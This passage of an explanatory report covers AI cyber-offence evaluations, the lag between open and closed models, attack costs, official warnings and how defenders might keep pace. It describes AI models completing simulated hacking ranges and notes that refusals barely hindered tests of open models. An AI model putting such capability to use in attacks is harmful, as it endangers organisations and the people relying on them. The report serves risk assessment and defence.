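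GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI tested, came out in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of about seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long task. AISI gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

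A second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. It was much cheaper to run, though. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the model can't do a necessary step, all 71 would fail.

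Refusals hardly hindered AISI's tests of open models, and a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its parameters. AISI acknowledges that open models also have benefits. For example, a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and no provider can change or discontinue it.

The lag gives a rough forecast of when open models might match the strongest closed ones:

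| Closed model | Announced or released | Open equivalent, if the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

Officials have made similar forecasts. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI estimated in June that the lag was perhaps five to seven months, and said that open models could soon match Mythos. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote in December that abilities comparable to Astra's would likely reach open models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Haigh relied on AISI's work, so the two forecasts are not independent.

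AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The open models it tested had only caught up with closed models from before that jump. The best check on the forecast for Astra would be to test whether any open model has matched Mythos Preview by now. The forecasts could also be too cautious. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying of Zero Energy that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

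Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders time, which helps only if they use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes this argument, describing a brief "defender's window" in which defenders can use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good ones. OpenAI would benefit from selling models to those defenders, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, describes the same window.

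### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint statement. They said that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

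The Five Eyes agencies gave organisations much the same advice that the NCSC would give in December, and urged defenders to use AI themselves. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* quotes their explanation that adversaries were already using AI "to move faster and more effectively".

CNA fairly described the three-page statement as light on detail and mostly a repeat of standard advice. The agencies gave no probabilities or measurements, so no event in the following months could have proved them wrong. But they may know of attacks they can't make public, and their advice would be sound even if AI mattered less than they feared. However, they are more likely to be blamed for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, which is a reason to look for independent evidence.

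### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The answer probably depends on the organisation, since attackers and defenders can use the same models but not every defender can act on what a model finds.

AI helps attackers exploit known flaws before defenders fix them. NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* reported in May 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and forecast that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If attackers need 20 days to produce an exploit and a company takes 30 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure grows to 28 days. Installing the fix in three days would reduce it to one day.

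Around the time of the Five Eyes statement, the US agency CISA cut the deadline for government bodies to deal with serious flaws to three days, citing AI. In December, the NCSC advised fixing them within hours. Many organisations can't work that quickly, because a hasty update may break something they depend on, and factories or power plants may have to schedule a shutdown first. In Verizon's data, software flaws already accounted for a growing share of breaches before the newest models appeared.

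Automated attacks tend to be noisy, which favours defenders. If an intruder takes 30 actions and each independently has a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that defenders notice at least one is 79%. For a quieter intruder with a 1% chance per action, it is 26%. ARTEX's conspicuous traffic gives defenders a chance to detect an intrusion, but only if someone reads the alerts within the few hours it may take.

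Old systems also favour attackers. If a manufacturer no longer supports a product, there may be no fix, even if a model finds the flaw quickly. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an article on the NCSC's annual report, describes energy-sector systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively. That costs money and may interrupt a service, and a language model can't do much about either problem.

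AI-assisted repair is defenders' best hope. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep project used an AI agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. Saxe points out that software makers can check a program with AI before they release it. A flaw fixed at that stage never exposes customers, so they don't have to install a fix before attackers exploit it. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power.

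Fixing flaws helps more when attackers' models tend to find the same ones as the software maker's model. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its maker uses a model to find and fix 80. If the attackers' model tends to miss the same flaws, it may find none of the remaining 20. If it is equally good but its misses are unrelated to those of the maker's model, it will find about 16, and the attackers may need only one.

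People also have to fix what the models find. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in October 2025 that the most underappreciated danger was AI revealing more weaknesses than organisations could deal with. If a model finds 500 flaws a month and a team can fix 200, 1,800 will remain unfixed after six months. According to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he expected organisations that could not use AI well for defence to suffer "quite a painful correction", but thought the country would be much better off in the end.

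Whitehouse and Saxe agree more than the official warnings might suggest. Both expect defenders to gain from AI, but Saxe thinks they will adopt it quickly because they are already losing to attackers. The record so far gives reason to doubt that they will move quickly. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes today's gaps to years of neglected technology and missing basic protections, and defenders had strong reasons to close those gaps long before AI.

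Few measurements of the overall balance exist. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and provided support in 337 cases, 80 of which were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through flaws in public-facing systems, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or weaknesses in remote access services. Attackers used all four routes before AI, so AI seems to be speeding up familiar attacks more than creating new ones. But the figures do not show how many attacks involved AI, and the year ended before Astra's release and soon after attackers began using ARTEX.

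### What would tell the views apart?

Sceptics and officials could both explain another record score on a cyber range. More reports that criminals use AI would not settle the matter either, because neither side denies that they do. A better test would follow similar organisations over time and compare those with good defences and those without. It should begin when an open-weight model as capable as Astra becomes available, since safeguards would no longer keep attackers from using such a model. The three views lead to different expectations:

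| View | Breaches at organisations with old systems and slow fixes | Breaches at organisations with fast fixes and AI-assisted defence |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than technical skill limits attackers, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspected of phishing | Little change | Little change |
| Defenders adopt AI fast enough to gain more than attackers, as Saxe argues | Little change, with few organisations left in this group | A fall |
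| AI widens the gap between strong and weak defenders, as the NCSC forecast | A clear rise | Little change or a fall |

If breaches rose sharply among both weakly defended organisations and the rest, even the NCSC's forecast would have been too mild. The total number of breaches would be less informative than separate counts for each group, because a rise among weakly defended organisations could cancel out a fall among the rest.

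The comparison would not need an enormous sample. If 2% of 10,000 weakly defended firms suffered a breach in one year and 3% in the next, the increase from 200 firms to 300 would be far too large to explain by chance. The harder problem is counting breaches the same way each year, since AI may also help companies discover intrusions they would once have missed. Investigators could reduce this by counting only events that nobody can overlook, such as ransomware that shuts down a company's operations.

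Incident reports should also record how attackers got in and how experienced they were. If a lack of technical skill had been holding attackers back and AI now makes up for it, more breaches should begin with software flaws, and police should find more beginners behind serious attacks. If only established groups breached more victims, AI would mainly be making skilled attackers faster.
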